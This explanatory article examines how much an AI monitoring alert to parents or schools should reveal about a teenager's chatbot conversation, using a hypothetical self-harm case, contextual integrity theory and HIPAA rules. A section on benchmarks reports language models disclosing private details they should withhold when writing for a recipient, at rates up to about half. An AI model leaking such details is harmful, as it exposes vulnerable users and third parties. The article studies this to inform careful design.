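# How much an alert from an AI monitoring system should disclose

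## What does an alert from an AI monitoring system contain?

An AI monitoring system, or monitor, is software that reads conversations or other activity and flags signs of danger. An alert is a message that the monitor's operator sends to a person or organization because of a flag. The subject of an alert is the person whose activity it reveals, and the recipient is whoever gets it and is expected to act. Schools have had monitors on students' laptops since at least 2020, and chatbot companies started later. *Introducing parental controls* (2025) announced OpenAI's alerts to the parents of teenagers who use ChatGPT. A month earlier, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide had sued the company, according to Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025). Meta followed with its own alerts in *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026).

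Suppose that Leah, who is 16, is using a chatbot for a history essay. At 11:40 on a Tuesday night, she stops working on the essay and writes that she has started hurting herself again since a breakup, and that some nights she would rather not wake up. The breakup was with a girl called Sophie, and Leah's parents do not know that she dates girls. Her father has linked his account to hers, so the company can reach him, and it has to decide what to tell him. The steps in this hypothetical case are close to those that real companies describe.

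### From detection to follow-up

The first step is detection, in which the monitor flags Leah's message as possible self-harm. No person has learned anything yet, and her message is on the company's servers, as it would have been anyway. Whether Leah knows about the flag depends on the product. OpenAI lets adults name a friend or relative whom it may contact in a crisis. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, the company reviews the message and alerts the contact only after notifying the user that it may do so. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, which gives instructions for parents, describes no such notice to a teenager.

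The next step is human review, in which a trained person checks the flagged case before any alert goes out. Meta has people review every chat that its monitor flags. OpenAI has reviewers evaluate concerns about self-harm, and for adults' trusted contacts it aims to finish within an hour, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). To judge whether Leah means what she wrote, a reviewer will probably want to read the surrounding messages, including those about Sophie, and may therefore learn more about Leah's evening than her father ever will.

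A brief alert makes it easy to overlook that a reviewer may have read the conversation. OpenAI's promise that parents will not receive a transcript restricts only what parents see. If the reviewer decides that Leah was quoting a song and closes the case, she and her father may never find out that somebody read it.

Then the company sends the father the alert by email, text message or phone notification. He learns what the company chose to include, plus whatever he can work out himself.

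In the follow-up he learns much more, mostly from Leah. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises the friends and relatives of adults to open with a general question about how the person is feeling, ask plainly about suicide if they are worried, and call the emergency services if the danger seems immediate. The same advice would suit a parent. Leah learns that her father is worried, but she may not learn why, since he can follow all of that advice without mentioning the alert.

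### The fields an alert can carry

An alert can have up to nine kinds of content, and they differ a great deal in what they expose.

| Field | In Leah's case | What it gives away about her |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Leah, whose account is linked to yours | That she uses the chatbot and that something she did raised a flag |
| Type of concern | Possible self-harm | A fact about her mental health |
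| Urgency | Talk with her tonight | How pressing the reviewer thinks the danger is |
| Confidence | The reviewer is fairly sure, but not certain | Little; it mostly describes the monitor and the review |
| Time | Tuesday, 11:40 p.m. | That she was awake and online |
| Summary | A sentence or two in someone else's words | Whatever the writer of the summary puts in |
| Excerpt | Her own words | Everything in the passage, Sophie included |
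| Advice | How to begin the conversation; a crisis line | Nothing, unless the advice points to the type of concern |
| Contact for questions | A phone number or address | Nothing |

Emergency services separate urgency from confidence, which are easy to confuse. *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010), the standards body OASIS's format for public warnings, has separate entries for urgency, severity and certainty. The World Meteorological Organization's guide *CAP Alert Elements* lists the values. Urgency, for instance, runs from "Immediate" through "Expected", which calls for action within the hour, to "Past". Leah's case shows why the separation is useful. The danger could be grave, the reviewer only moderately sure of it, and the time available a few hours. A single label reading "high" would not distinguish between these. GoGuardian, whose Beacon software monitors students' devices,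 gives school staff a severity level, but its list of fields has no entry for confidence. Instead, it gives a general warning that an alert does not confirm immediate danger.

Advice discloses almost nothing about the subject, and recipients ask for it. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, showed parents and specialists in developmental psychology real conversations between young people and AI characters. The two groups disagreed about when to alert a parent, but both wanted alerts to include context and guidance for a constructive talk, and neither wanted raw transcripts. One participant suggested adding how often the behavior had recurred, which would take few words but disclose a lot. Leah's father would learn from "third time this month" that she has been hiding something for weeks.

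The usefulness of a contact for questions depends on what that person is allowed to disclose. OpenAI's support staff cannot give a parent the transcript. Schools may be able to share more. GFSD's *FAQs on Parent/Guardian alerts about self-harm searches*, a school district's page about GoGuardian's software, directs parents who want more information to the student support team or the principal, and warns that GoGuardian will not discuss details by phone.

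### Five disclosure levels

An alert's disclosure level is how much it reveals. Five levels cover the range, and the examples below show what Leah's father might receive at each level a little after midnight.

1. A request to check in: "Please check in with Leah."
2. The type of concern: "Something Leah wrote to our chatbot may be a sign of self-harm. Please check in with her."
3. Type, urgency and time: "Something Leah wrote to our chatbot at 11:40 p.m. may be a sign of self-harm. Please talk with her tonight."
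4. A short summary: "At 11:40 p.m. Leah wrote to our chatbot that she has started hurting herself again after a breakup and sometimes wishes she would not wake up. She mentioned no plan. Please talk with her tonight."
5. Excerpts or a transcript: "Our reviewer flagged this passage, which Leah wrote at 11:40 p.m.: 'I started hurting myself again after Sophie left. Some nights I'd rather not wake up. My parents don't even know I was with her.' Please talk with her tonight."

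Every level identifies the person the alert is about, because a parent with two daughters has to know which one it concerns. The sender can add advice, a contact and a statement of confidence to any of the five levels.

Up to level 3, the father gets a category and a time, but nothing of what Leah wrote. Level 4 adds a summary, and a person or software has to choose what goes into it. The summary above mentions the breakup but not Sophie, though a less careful writer could have named her. At level 5, the father reads Leah's words as she typed them unless someone edits the excerpt, and he learns about his daughter's sexuality from a chatbot company. Unlike the summary, though, the excerpt lets him judge for himself whether the reviewer understood her correctly.

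The same monitor can send alerts of different levels to different people. GoGuardian's alerts to school staff include screenshots and recent browsing history, which makes them level 5. The email to parents that GFSD reproduces is much less detailed. It says that the child was "recently" looking at content related to suicide or self-harm on a school Chromebook and that the parent should check immediately, which makes it level 3 with a vague time. The sample message that OpenAI publishes for trusted contacts mentions suicide as the concern but gives no details of the conversation, so it is level 2.

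Parents' stated preferences cover most of this range. In *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 parents about invented exchanges between children and chatbots. Twenty wanted alerts about flagged activity, 13 wanted full transcripts to review afterwards and 8 wanted summaries; some wanted more than one. Parents of older children asked for transcripts less often. The researchers chose exchanges that looked harmless at first sight, such as a child trying to get around a school firewall, so the counts are weak evidence about what a parent would want on a night like Leah's. They also didn't interview any children.

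### What a recipient can infer

Level 1 protects Leah's privacy less than its wording suggests. Her father can see that the message came from a chatbot company, and these companies do not normally contact parents about their children, so he will gather that she wrote something alarming. If he also knows that this company alerts parents only about self-harm, he can infer the type of concern, and he learns as much from a level 1 alert as from a level 2 alert. A link to a suicide helpline at the bottom of the message would also reveal the type of concern.

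American law on addiction treatment deals with a similar problem. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), a facility that the public knows only as a place for addiction care may not acknowledge that a named patient is there unless the patient has consented in writing or a court has ordered it. Such an acknowledgement would reveal the patient's diagnosis. The rules permit the acknowledgement at facilities that the public does not know only for addiction care, where it reveals almost nothing.

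By the same logic, a bare request to check in reveals less when a company sends alerts for several reasons. OpenAI's alerts to parents cover self-harm, signs of disordered eating, and accounts deactivated over conversations about violence, and they name the type of concern. If they didn't, a parent would have to guess among the three and might well guess wrong. A father who suspects that his daughter has been threatening somebody will start a very different conversation from the one Leah needs.

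An alert's tone can also imply more than the sender knows. The email that GFSD quotes opens with an order in capital letters to check on the child immediately, then says the parent may disregard the message if the search was for homework. A parent who sees the capitals first could reasonably assume that the school knows something is wrong, when the software has only matched a web page.

Parents who know that alerts exist may take not receiving one as a sign that all is well. Both OpenAI and GFSD warn that their systems will not catch every case, but a warning on a help page is easy to forget.

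### False alerts, missed cases and three aims

An alert is false if its subject is not in the danger it suggests. For example, Leah might have been pasting song lyrics or writing a monologue for a character. A missed case is a real danger for which no alert goes out. The monitor may fail to flag the message, the reviewer may dismiss it, or the parent may never have linked the accounts.

Some dangers don't fit any of the monitor's categories. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) reports an audit of 17 safety systems, none of which has a category for a user disclosing harm by someone else. Its opening example is a girl who asks a chatbot for homework help and mentions that her arm hurts, because her mother's boyfriend gets angry when she makes mistakes. If Leah had written something like that, a monitor built on those categories would have had no category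 for it. Sending an alert to her home might also have been a mistake.

Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that concern a real danger. It does not count missed cases. A company can usually raise it by alerting only when the signs are unmistakable, but will then miss more teenagers who express themselves less clearly. OpenAI and Meta have both chosen to alert on less certain signs. OpenAI judged that it was better to risk sometimes raising a false alarm than to stay silent, and Meta alerts the parent when a teenager's intent is ambiguous. Some of their alerts will therefore concern teenagers who are in no danger, and any private detail in those alerts exposes the teenager for no benefit.

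The designer of an alert tries to protect the subject's privacy, give the recipient enough information to act, and limit the harm if the alert is false. The first two aims can conflict because useful details are often private. But privacy can also serve safety. If Leah stops typing about a problem because she is being monitored, the system can't flag it. Specialists interviewed by Yu and colleagues warned that constant oversight would make teenagers less open, and one doubted that any young person would willingly use a service that logged every conversation for parents.

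A more detailed alert can reduce the harm of a false alarm or increase it. If Leah was copying out lyrics, a level 5 alert might let her father recognize the song and go back to bed, while a level 2 alert would send him to her room, frightened, at half past midnight. If she was drafting a short story based on her own life, a level 5 alert would tell him about Sophie even though Leah was in no danger.

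## When does an alert violate someone's privacy?

Under contextual integrity, a widely used theory of privacy, a flow of information violates privacy only if it breaks the norms of the setting that the information came from. Adding a fact to an alert therefore doesn't necessarily reduce Leah's privacy, and a longer alert isn't always worse than a shorter one. For example, a patient loses no privacy by describing a rash to a doctor, but the doctor violates the patient's privacy by mentioning it to the patient's employer, even though only one more person has learned a small fact.

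### The five parameters

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed the theory in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public, for example by closed-circuit television, when the people on camera are not hiding anything. Her answer relied on two kinds of norm. Norms of appropriateness determine what kinds of information people may reveal in a setting, and norms of distribution determine where that information may go. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (2005) explains that in medicine it is appropriate for patients to share details of their physical condition but not their salary.

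Nissenbaum's book *Privacy in Context* (2010) describes such norms with five parameters. The subject is the person the information is about, the sender passes it on, and the recipient gets it. The type of information might be a diagnosis, a salary or a home address. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information may pass, such as confidentiality, consent, notice or need. Subjects, senders and recipients all act in roles. If Leah's aunt also taught at Leah's school, it might be proper for her to hear some things as an aunt but not as a teacher.

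Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, argues that an analyst has to specify all five parameters, because a change in one is easy to miss. For example, a street camera changes the transmission principle even if the information stays the same, because people can see who is looking at them on the street but not who is watching through a camera. Defenders of street cameras overlook this change when they argue that any passer-by could see what the camera sees.

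Settings such as healthcare and education also have purposes, which Nissenbaum considers their most important and most disputed feature. For instance, people disagree about whether doctors should respect whatever patients choose or have a duty to steer patients' choices.

### The steps for judging a new flow

The 2010 book sets out nine steps for judging a new practice. *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research* (Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak, 2024) classifies the first five as descriptive and the last four as evaluative. In the descriptive steps, the analyst identifies the setting, fills in the five parameters and compares the new flow with the setting's existing norms. A departure from those norms is a prima facie violation, meaning it counts as a violation unless someone can justify it. The analyst then considers the harms, the threats to autonomy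 and fairness, any shift in power, and the effect on the setting's purposes, and finally recommends for or against the practice.

Nissenbaum acknowledges that without the evaluative steps, the theory would rule out every innovation. Her example of a justified departure is doctors' duty to report certain diseases to health officials. The duty overrides patients' confidentiality, but she accepts it in her 2010 book because it supports the values of healthcare.

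A later version of the steps also covers practices so new that no norm applies to them. Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, in *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, call this a lacuna and evaluate it the same way as a breach.

### Leah's alert, with one change at a time

Suppose Leah's father gets the level 2 alert, which mentions only possible self-harm, and nobody asked Leah beforehand. The table compares the alert with the conversation it came from.

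| Parameter | Leah's conversation | The level 2 alert |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Leah, and Sophie too | Leah |
| Sender | Leah | The chatbot company |
| Recipient | The chatbot and the company that runs it | Her father, as the parent of a minor |
| Type of information | An essay, self-harm, a breakup, whom she dates | Possible self-harm |
| Transmission principle | The company uses her words to answer her | A reviewer thinks her father needs to know; Leah has not consented |

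The company's own review is also a new flow of information. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, apply the theory to AI companies' reports to the police and assess each stage separately, from detection to later use in court. They accept detection and review for preventing abuse, provided the company discloses their scope and standards. By that reasoning, a company that never told Leah about its reviewers would need to justify the review even if it sent no alert, because a stranger has already read about Sophie.

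The alert differs from the original conversation on every line of the table, so it needs a justification. It is likely to embarrass the daughter, cause an argument, and make her confide less in future. Her father also has a lot of power over her, since she is 16. All this has to be weighed against the danger that she will seriously injure or kill herself. Keeping children alive is one of the purposes of family life, and her father is in the house and can act within minutes. If he is likely to help, the level 2 alert is justified.

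Now suppose the company sends the same words to Leah's school. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026), a study of how language models share private information, treats sharing as right only if the situation calls for the information and the recipient has a legitimate role. Leah's situation still calls for somebody to know. But the alert fails this test because her school had no part in a conversation she had at home, it can discipline her as well as help her, and nobody there will read the message at midnight. The alert would be more likely to pass if she had written on a school laptop that she knew the school monitored, and if the alert went to a counselor whose job is to help with such things.

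If the father receives the transcript instead of the category, the alert violates the privacy of both his daughter and Sophie. He needs to know that his daughter may be hurting herself, but he does not need to know whom she dates. The transcript also discloses information about Sophie, who may never have used the chatbot.

An alert at any of the five disclosure levels can break a norm, so the transcript's length is not what makes it wrong. Nissenbaum rejects the idea that privacy means passing on as little data as possible. Her theory therefore differs from the minimum necessary rule in US health law, which limits a disclosure to what its purpose requires. An excerpt containing only the sentence "Some nights I'd rather not wake up" would be a level 5 alert, and it could well be acceptable. A level 1 alert, such as "Please check in with Leah", could be much worse. If Leah had been writing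 to a support service for gay teenagers, the sender's name would have revealed her sexuality to her father.

Finally, suppose Leah agreed in advance that the company could tell her father about signs of self-harm, much as adults choose trusted contacts. Her consent makes the level 2 alert a flow she expected, which removes most of the case against it. Sending the transcript would still violate her privacy, because she agreed only to his learning about self-harm. Nissenbaum also denies that notice and consent are enough to make a practice acceptable whatever its content. A teenager may not feel free to refuse when her father is setting up her account.

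### What users think about consent and recipients

Users seem to care about consent, as the theory predicts, but there is less evidence that they care about who receives their conversations. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 American adults who use ChatGPT. Each person rated 30 short scenarios in which someone shared their conversations. The researchers randomly varied seven features of the scenarios, including the recipient, the purpose, and whether the user had consented.

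Collecting data without telling the user lowered the average rating of appropriateness by about 4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with asking for consent in advance. Telling users without asking them was rated about as appropriate as asking for consent. Neither the recipient (a hospital, an insurer, a government agency or a big technology company) nor the purpose (such as assessing mental health or personalizing advertisements) made a detectable difference. Even the baseline scenario scored only about 41, although the user had consented, the recipient was a hospital, and the data had been anonymized and stripped of identifying details.

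These results support telling users about alerts before they start to type. They are weaker evidence on who should receive the alerts. Every recipient in the survey was an organization or a university researcher. None was a parent, a friend or a school, and no scenario involved an emergency. People who see no difference between an insurer and a hospital may still care a lot whether an alert goes to a mother or a headteacher. Anonymity raised the ratings slightly, but an alert can't offer it because it has to identify its subject.

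### Apple's parent notification

Whether an alert violates someone's privacy can depend heavily on who receives it. In August 2021, Apple announced that its Messages app would check photos on children's accounts for sexually explicit content if a parent turned the feature on. The app would warn the child, and if the child chose not to view or send the photo, nothing more would happen. If a child under 13 went ahead, Apple would notify the parent's account. Children from 13 to 17 would get the warning too, but Apple would not notify their parents.

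EFF, an American digital rights group, objected that the plan assumed a safe home. A notification could reveal a child's sexuality to parents who would punish the child or throw them out. A ten-year-old might photograph bruises that a parent had left under the child's clothes, and the software could mistake the picture for a nude and notify that parent. An abuser could also make an adult partner use a "child" account. EFF expected many mistakes too, such as flags on swimsuit photos, but many of its objections would apply even to software that made no mistakes. It wanted Apple to build a better reporting tool instead, so that the child could decide whether to tell anyone and whom to tell. In the theory's terms, EFF wanted to change both the recipient and the transmission principle.

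Apple dropped the notifications before launch, a decision that MacRumors, a news site about Apple, attributes to advocacy groups' warnings about abusive parents. *Revised Messages Communication Safety Feature in iOS 15.2* (2021) describes a version that blurs the image, warns the child, and offers help contacting someone they trust. EFF had offered plausible scenarios and some statistics about violence in the home, but no estimate of how many children the notifications would harm or protect. Because the notifications never launched, nobody could measure either number.

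A shorter message would not have met the objection. If a child has a hostile parent, an accurate alert that revealed only that the child had sent an explicit photo could still do serious harm. Similarly, if Leah hurts herself because of how her father treats her, even a level 2 alert goes to the wrong person.

Contextual integrity can take hostile parents into account, because its evaluative steps cover harm and power. But in practice its norms apply to roles, and a company usually knows only that a man is registered as the parent. The norms can also be unfair to begin with. Nissenbaum has written that they may reveal "the oppressive victories of some interests over others", and a custom that entitles parents to know everything could be one of those victories. *Trojan Horse*, a law article opposed to the theory, cites work by Nora McDonald and Andrea Forte, who concluded that contextual integrity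 would further marginalize vulnerable people.

### Do language models follow such norms?

If a company uses a language model to write its level 4 summaries, the model determines whether they include Sophie's name. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) traces research on how models handle such choices back to two benchmarks. ConfAIde (2023) tested whether models follow the norms that apply to information from a conversation. PrivacyLens (2024) tested what models do when they act as agents, for instance when they send messages for a user.

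*CI-Work* (2026) comes closest to the task of writing an alert. It gives a model an office task and, usually, four pieces of information that the recipient needs and four that the recipient should not get. The benchmark contains 1,000 such pieces, or about 125 cases. Violation rates for nine models ranged from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3. Both models date from early 2025, so newer ones may do better. Conveying more of the necessary information was correlated with more violations (0.39), a result that may last longer than the rates. If summaries of teenagers' conversations follow the same pattern, a model that tells parents more of what they need will also tend to reveal more information they should not get.

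Other tests vary who receives the information. CIMemories (2025) gives models a stored profile of a user and a series of tasks, and the facts that a model should mention depend on the recipient. Frontier models of the time broke this norm for up to 69% of the facts, according to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026). *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) changes one of three parameters at a time, with 100 situations for each. In one situation, a coworker knows that Jordan has a chronic illness, and the person asking is a specialist, a relative, an employer, a stranger or a journalist. A company could test its alerts the same way by giving a model Leah's conversation and changing only the recipient.

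Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position: Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models*, argue that research of this kind uses the theory's vocabulary without its substance. They reviewed nine studies, including ConfAIde and PrivacyLens. None used the theory's evaluative steps, and all substituted something else for norms, usually laws or survey participants' answers. Neither is a good substitute. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy, and patients may dislike disease reporting even though it serves public health. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also point out that models often change their answers when someone rewords a question or reorders the options, and that none of the studies controlled for this. Some of the apparent violations may therefore be effects of wording.

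Later work has tended to agree with them. In *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) extend the criticism and add that many tools that claim to apply the theory only filter out a fixed list of sensitive items. *CI-Work* is open to a similar objection, because GPT-5.2 both generated the test material and judged the results, so the violation rates partly measure whether nine other models agree with GPT-5.2.

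Shvartzshnaider and Duddu allow that such tests can be useful for checking compliance, as long as researchers don't claim to be measuring privacy in Nissenbaum's sense. If a company that sends alerts instructs its model never to mention a teenager's relationships, a test can show how often the model mentions them anyway, but people still have to decide whether the instruction is right.

### Unsettled norms and no rate of exchange

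The verdicts on Leah's alert depended on norms from family life, but she was talking to a chatbot, and it is unclear which norms apply there. Cheon and colleagues compare talking to a chatbot with confidential counseling, private messaging, and posting online. Counseling has an established exception for serious danger, which the level 2 alert probably fits, and private messaging has a similar exception for emergencies. If talking to a chatbot is more like posting online, Leah should have expected a monitor. Each comparison is imperfect, since a chatbot company has no professional duty of confidentiality and Leah did not write for an audience. Cheon and colleagues therefore start from the principle that companies may use conversations only to respond to the user, and must justify any other use. They describe this principle as their own normative choice and do not claim that users already hold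 it.

People also disagree about the norms of parental monitoring. In *From "Fail Fast" to "Mature Safely"*, Ma, Alsoubai and colleagues (2026) review earlier research and report that parental control apps can invade teenagers' privacy while overwhelming parents with irrelevant information. They designed an alternative in which teenagers upload their own messages, see what the software flags and correct its mistakes. A company that followed their approach would show Leah the flag first, but many parents would expect to be told at once. Without an agreed norm to compare an alert with, the verdict depends almost entirely on the evaluative steps, and two careful people could follow those steps and disagree. *Trojan Horse* reports a similar complaint from a critic named Rule, who finds the theory too ambiguous to yield definite results.

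Even with settled norms, the theory would provide no way to decide how much privacy to give up for a gain in safety. Nissenbaum thinks it is a mistake to look for one. In her view, people who talk of trading privacy for security have confused privacy with secrecy. If a parent needs information to keep a child safe, and the flow is appropriate, the child has given up no privacy. This works well when everyone knows that the danger is real, but a company that sends alerts does not know whether it is, and it has to choose a policy for thousands of teenagers at once.

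Suppose the company's alerts have a positive predictive value of 10%. Out of every 100 teenagers whose parents receive one, 10 are in danger and 90 are not. The parents of those 90 now suspect them of self-harm, though they never needed to be told anything. If the company followed Nissenbaum's steps, it would consider the harm to the 90, the danger to the 10, and what families are for. It would still have no way to tell whether 10% is high enough, or whether 1% would be.

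## What can health privacy rules teach about how much to say?

American hospitals also have to decide what to reveal in thousands of cases at once. Since 2003, a federal rule has made them decide what each disclosure is for and reveal only what that purpose reasonably requires. The rule doesn't specify how much privacy to give up for a given gain in safety either.

The minimum necessary standard is part of the privacy regulations under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996. It limits what a hospital sends out, what its own staff may look at, and what it may request from other organizations.

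### Four steps from a purpose to a message

A hospital starts with the purpose of the disclosure, because that determines which facts are necessary. An insurer deciding whether to pay for an X-ray needs to know what the doctor X-rayed and why, but it doesn't need the patient's psychiatric history. The legal text, in eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, limits disclosure to what is "reasonably necessary", so a hospital doesn't have to prove that it could not have disclosed less.

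Next, the hospital identifies which staff need the information to do their jobs, and which categories of it each group needs. In its guidance *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, the US Department of Health and Human Services accepts that doctors and nurses treating a patient may need the whole record. A billing clerk would normally need much less.

For routine disclosures, the hospital sets standard content in advance so that nobody has to review each one. The rules on gun background checks show how little such a message can contain. Certain public bodies may report people who are barred from owning a gun for mental health reasons to the national background check database. They may send the person's identity and a few other details, but the text in eCFR forbids them to include diagnostic or clinical information, which isn't needed to establish whether the person may buy a gun.

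Finally, the hospital reviews unusual disclosures one at a time, against criteria that it has written beforehand.

A hospital may not send an entire medical record unless it can specifically justify sending all of it. According to HHS's *Minimum Necessary*, it can make that justification once, in a written policy, and then send whole records for the purposes listed there. For a company that monitors conversations, the closest equivalent is a transcript. By analogy, the company could send one only if it had explained why a smaller amount would not be enough.

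The rules also cover requests for more information. A hospital may accept a requester's word that a request is limited to the minimum necessary, but only if doing so is reasonable and the requester is a public official, another organization bound by HIPAA, a professional working for the hospital, or a researcher with the right paperwork. The list does not include relatives. HHS adds that the hospital can always make its own decision. Under a similar rule for alerts, a parent's request for the full conversation could lead the company to reconsider how much to send, but the company would still decide.

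### The exceptions, and why a treating doctor gets more

The standard does not apply to six kinds of use or disclosure:

- disclosures to a healthcare provider for treatment, and providers' requests for them;
- disclosures to the patient;
- uses and disclosures that the patient has authorized;
- those that HIPAA's administrative rules require, such as standard electronic billing data;
- disclosures that HHS needs in order to enforce the privacy rules;
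- those that another law requires.

The exception for treatment exists because a doctor often cannot know in advance which fact will matter. A patient with a broken wrist may be taking a drug that reacts badly with the anesthetic, and a colleague who sent only the X-ray would leave that out. HHS's *FAQ 208* explains that the exception covers disclosures between providers, but that a hospital must still limit which of its own staff can see a patient's information, even for treatment.

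The National Committee on Vital and Health Statistics, which advises the department, also gives an ethical reason. Its *Recommendation on the HIPAA Minimum Necessary Standard* (2016), a letter to the health secretary, argues that the same patient who loses some privacy through the treatment exception gets better care. This reasoning would support a detailed alert about Leah if she is in danger, but not about teenagers who were never in danger, and the company cannot tell the two groups apart when it writes its template.

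Authorization works differently from treatment. Once a patient has signed a valid authorization, the patient's wishes determine how much the hospital shares, and NCVHS warns hospitals against sending less than the patient agreed to. Some witnesses worried about authorizations given under pressure, such as by people who must sign a release to get a job. The committee thought HHS should address that pressure directly rather than apply the minimum necessary standard. Under contextual integrity, by contrast, Leah's consent alone would not determine how much a company may tell her father.

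### The answering machine as a minimal alert

A message left on a home answering machine is like an alert in that the sender wants somebody to act but cannot control who receives it. HHS permits such messages but advises providers to limit what they reveal. A doctor's office might leave only its name, its number and what is needed to confirm an appointment, or just ask the patient to call back.

The request to call back reveals very little, but it works because the patient can get everything else by phone. The office can also check who is calling before it discusses anything private.

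In the same way, "Please check in with Leah" could start a conversation between Leah and her father. She knows far more about her evening than the company does, and she can decide whether to mention Sophie. But she may be frightened and say that she is fine, and her father would not know enough to doubt her. A patient who returns a doctor's call, by contrast, will normally get a truthful answer. An appointment reminder can also usually wait until morning, while a minimal alert about self-harm probably needs to convey some urgency and include a way for the father to get advice if the conversation goes badly.

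The guidance does not discuss what the caller's name can reveal, as a cancer clinic's would, but it does cover how messages are delivered. Providers must accommodate reasonable requests for confidential delivery, such as a closed envelope instead of a postcard, or a post office box instead of a home address. A notification on a locked phone is rather like a postcard. Leah's younger brother could read it on a phone lying on the kitchen table, even if the same wording would have been fine in an email that only her father opened.

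Providers may also leave a message with a relative who answers the phone. HHS tells them to use professional judgment about whether this is in the patient's interest, and to limit what they disclose. So even a routine message about a prescription requires a decision about the person who answers. A company that sends alerts automatically makes that decision once, when it lets someone register as a parent.

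### When the threat is serious and imminent

HIPAA covers a threat of suicide under a separate provision from an appointment reminder. Under the text in eCFR, a provider may disclose information without the patient's permission if it believes in good faith that the disclosure is necessary to prevent or lessen a serious and imminent threat to somebody's health or safety, and that the recipient is reasonably able to prevent or lessen that threat.

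The condition on recipients excludes people who have an interest in knowing but could not help prevent the harm. HHS's *FAQ 520* gives the example of a teenage patient who credibly threatens to seriously injure fellow students. The therapist may alert the police, a parent, school administrators, campus police or others who could prevent it. At midnight, Leah's father would meet this condition, but her school probably would not.

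The minimum necessary standard still applies to these disclosures. They are not among the six exceptions, and a table in the 2016 letter from NCVHS lists them as subject to the standard. NCVHS wrote there that the scope of the disclosure would "presumably" depend on the emergency, which shows that the department's own advisers were inferring how the two rules fit together. A therapist might reasonably tell the police where a patient is, what weapon he has, and whom he has threatened, but the emergency would not justify describing his marriage unless that helped someone stop him.

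HHS applied the same provision during the Covid-19 pandemic. Its guidance allowed hospitals to give a list of infected patients to ambulance dispatchers only, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. The dispatcher could then warn a crew about the patient it was going to collect, so the crew could put on protective equipment without learning who else was infected.

Clinicians largely decide how serious and imminent a threat must be to justify disclosure. HHS's *FAQ 3002* says the department will not second-guess a health professional's good-faith belief. If a threat is not imminent, a provider may still be able to tell a minor's parents under other parts of the rules.

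HHS's revised privacy rule may drop the word "imminent". The rule was published on November 19, 2026, and takes effect on January 19, 2027, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by its audit office. The 2021 proposal behind the revision would have replaced "serious and imminent" with "serious and reasonably foreseeable", as the law firm Fenwick describes it. It would also have added an exception to the minimum necessary standard for coordinating patients' care. In July, another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), listed changes to both provisions as possible parts of the final rule. The new wording would matter in a case like Leah's, because "Some nights I'd rather not wake up" makes serious harm foreseeable, but it is much harder to call that harm imminent.

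### Tarasoff and the duty to protect

HIPAA permits but does not require a provider to warn people. A duty to act comes from state law, and its best-known source is the California Supreme Court's decision in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976).

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at the university hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who detained Poddar briefly and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

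The court held that a therapist in this position must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that may mean warning the victim, telling the police, or taking some other step. The psychologist had sent a detailed alert to the police, but they assessed Poddar themselves and decided he was harmless. One sentence to Tarasoff's family might have done more to save her than extra detail for the police.

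The judges also barred therapists from disclosing a confidence unless this was necessary to avert danger to others. Even then, therapists had to disclose it discreetly and protect as much of the patient's privacy as the danger allowed. Tarasoff would have needed to know who had threatened her and roughly when he might act, but not Poddar's diagnosis.

Professional codes set similar limits. Under the American Medical Association's code of ethics, physicians should restrict disclosures to the minimum necessary information and notify the patient when feasible. Under the American Counseling Association's code, counselors may reveal only essential information and should, where possible, tell clients beforehand and involve them in the decision. Both codes include telling the person concerned, a step that is missing from HIPAA's four and from OpenAI's instructions for parents. If a counselor said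 to Leah, "I'm going to have to call your father. What would you like me to tell him?", she could explain what would make things worse, and the message might then be more useful as well as more private.

*Tarasoff* fits Leah's case only loosely, since she has threatened nobody else. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeals court declined to extend the duty to a psychiatrist who had not warned a patient's parents that she might kill herself. The judges were concerned about confidentiality between therapist and patient. A therapist is often allowed to tell the parents of a suicidal teenager, but *Tarasoff* itself does not require it.

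### Warning people without naming the source

Public health departments have long given warnings that omit the most sensitive fact. In partner notification, a health worker tells a patient's sexual partners that they may have been exposed to an infection and offers them a test, but does not reveal who the patient is. The patient corresponds to the subject of an alert, and the partner to its recipient.

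Many partners act on this limited information. In *The Effectiveness of HIV Partner Counseling and Referral Services in Increasing Identification of HIV-Positive Individuals* (2007), Hogben, McNally and colleagues reviewed nine studies of HIV services. On average, health workers reached about two thirds of the partners patients named, and a little over 60% of those reached took a test. About a fifth of those tested had HIV. Multiplying these averages suggests that, of every 100 partners named, roughly 40 took a test and 8 learned they were infected.

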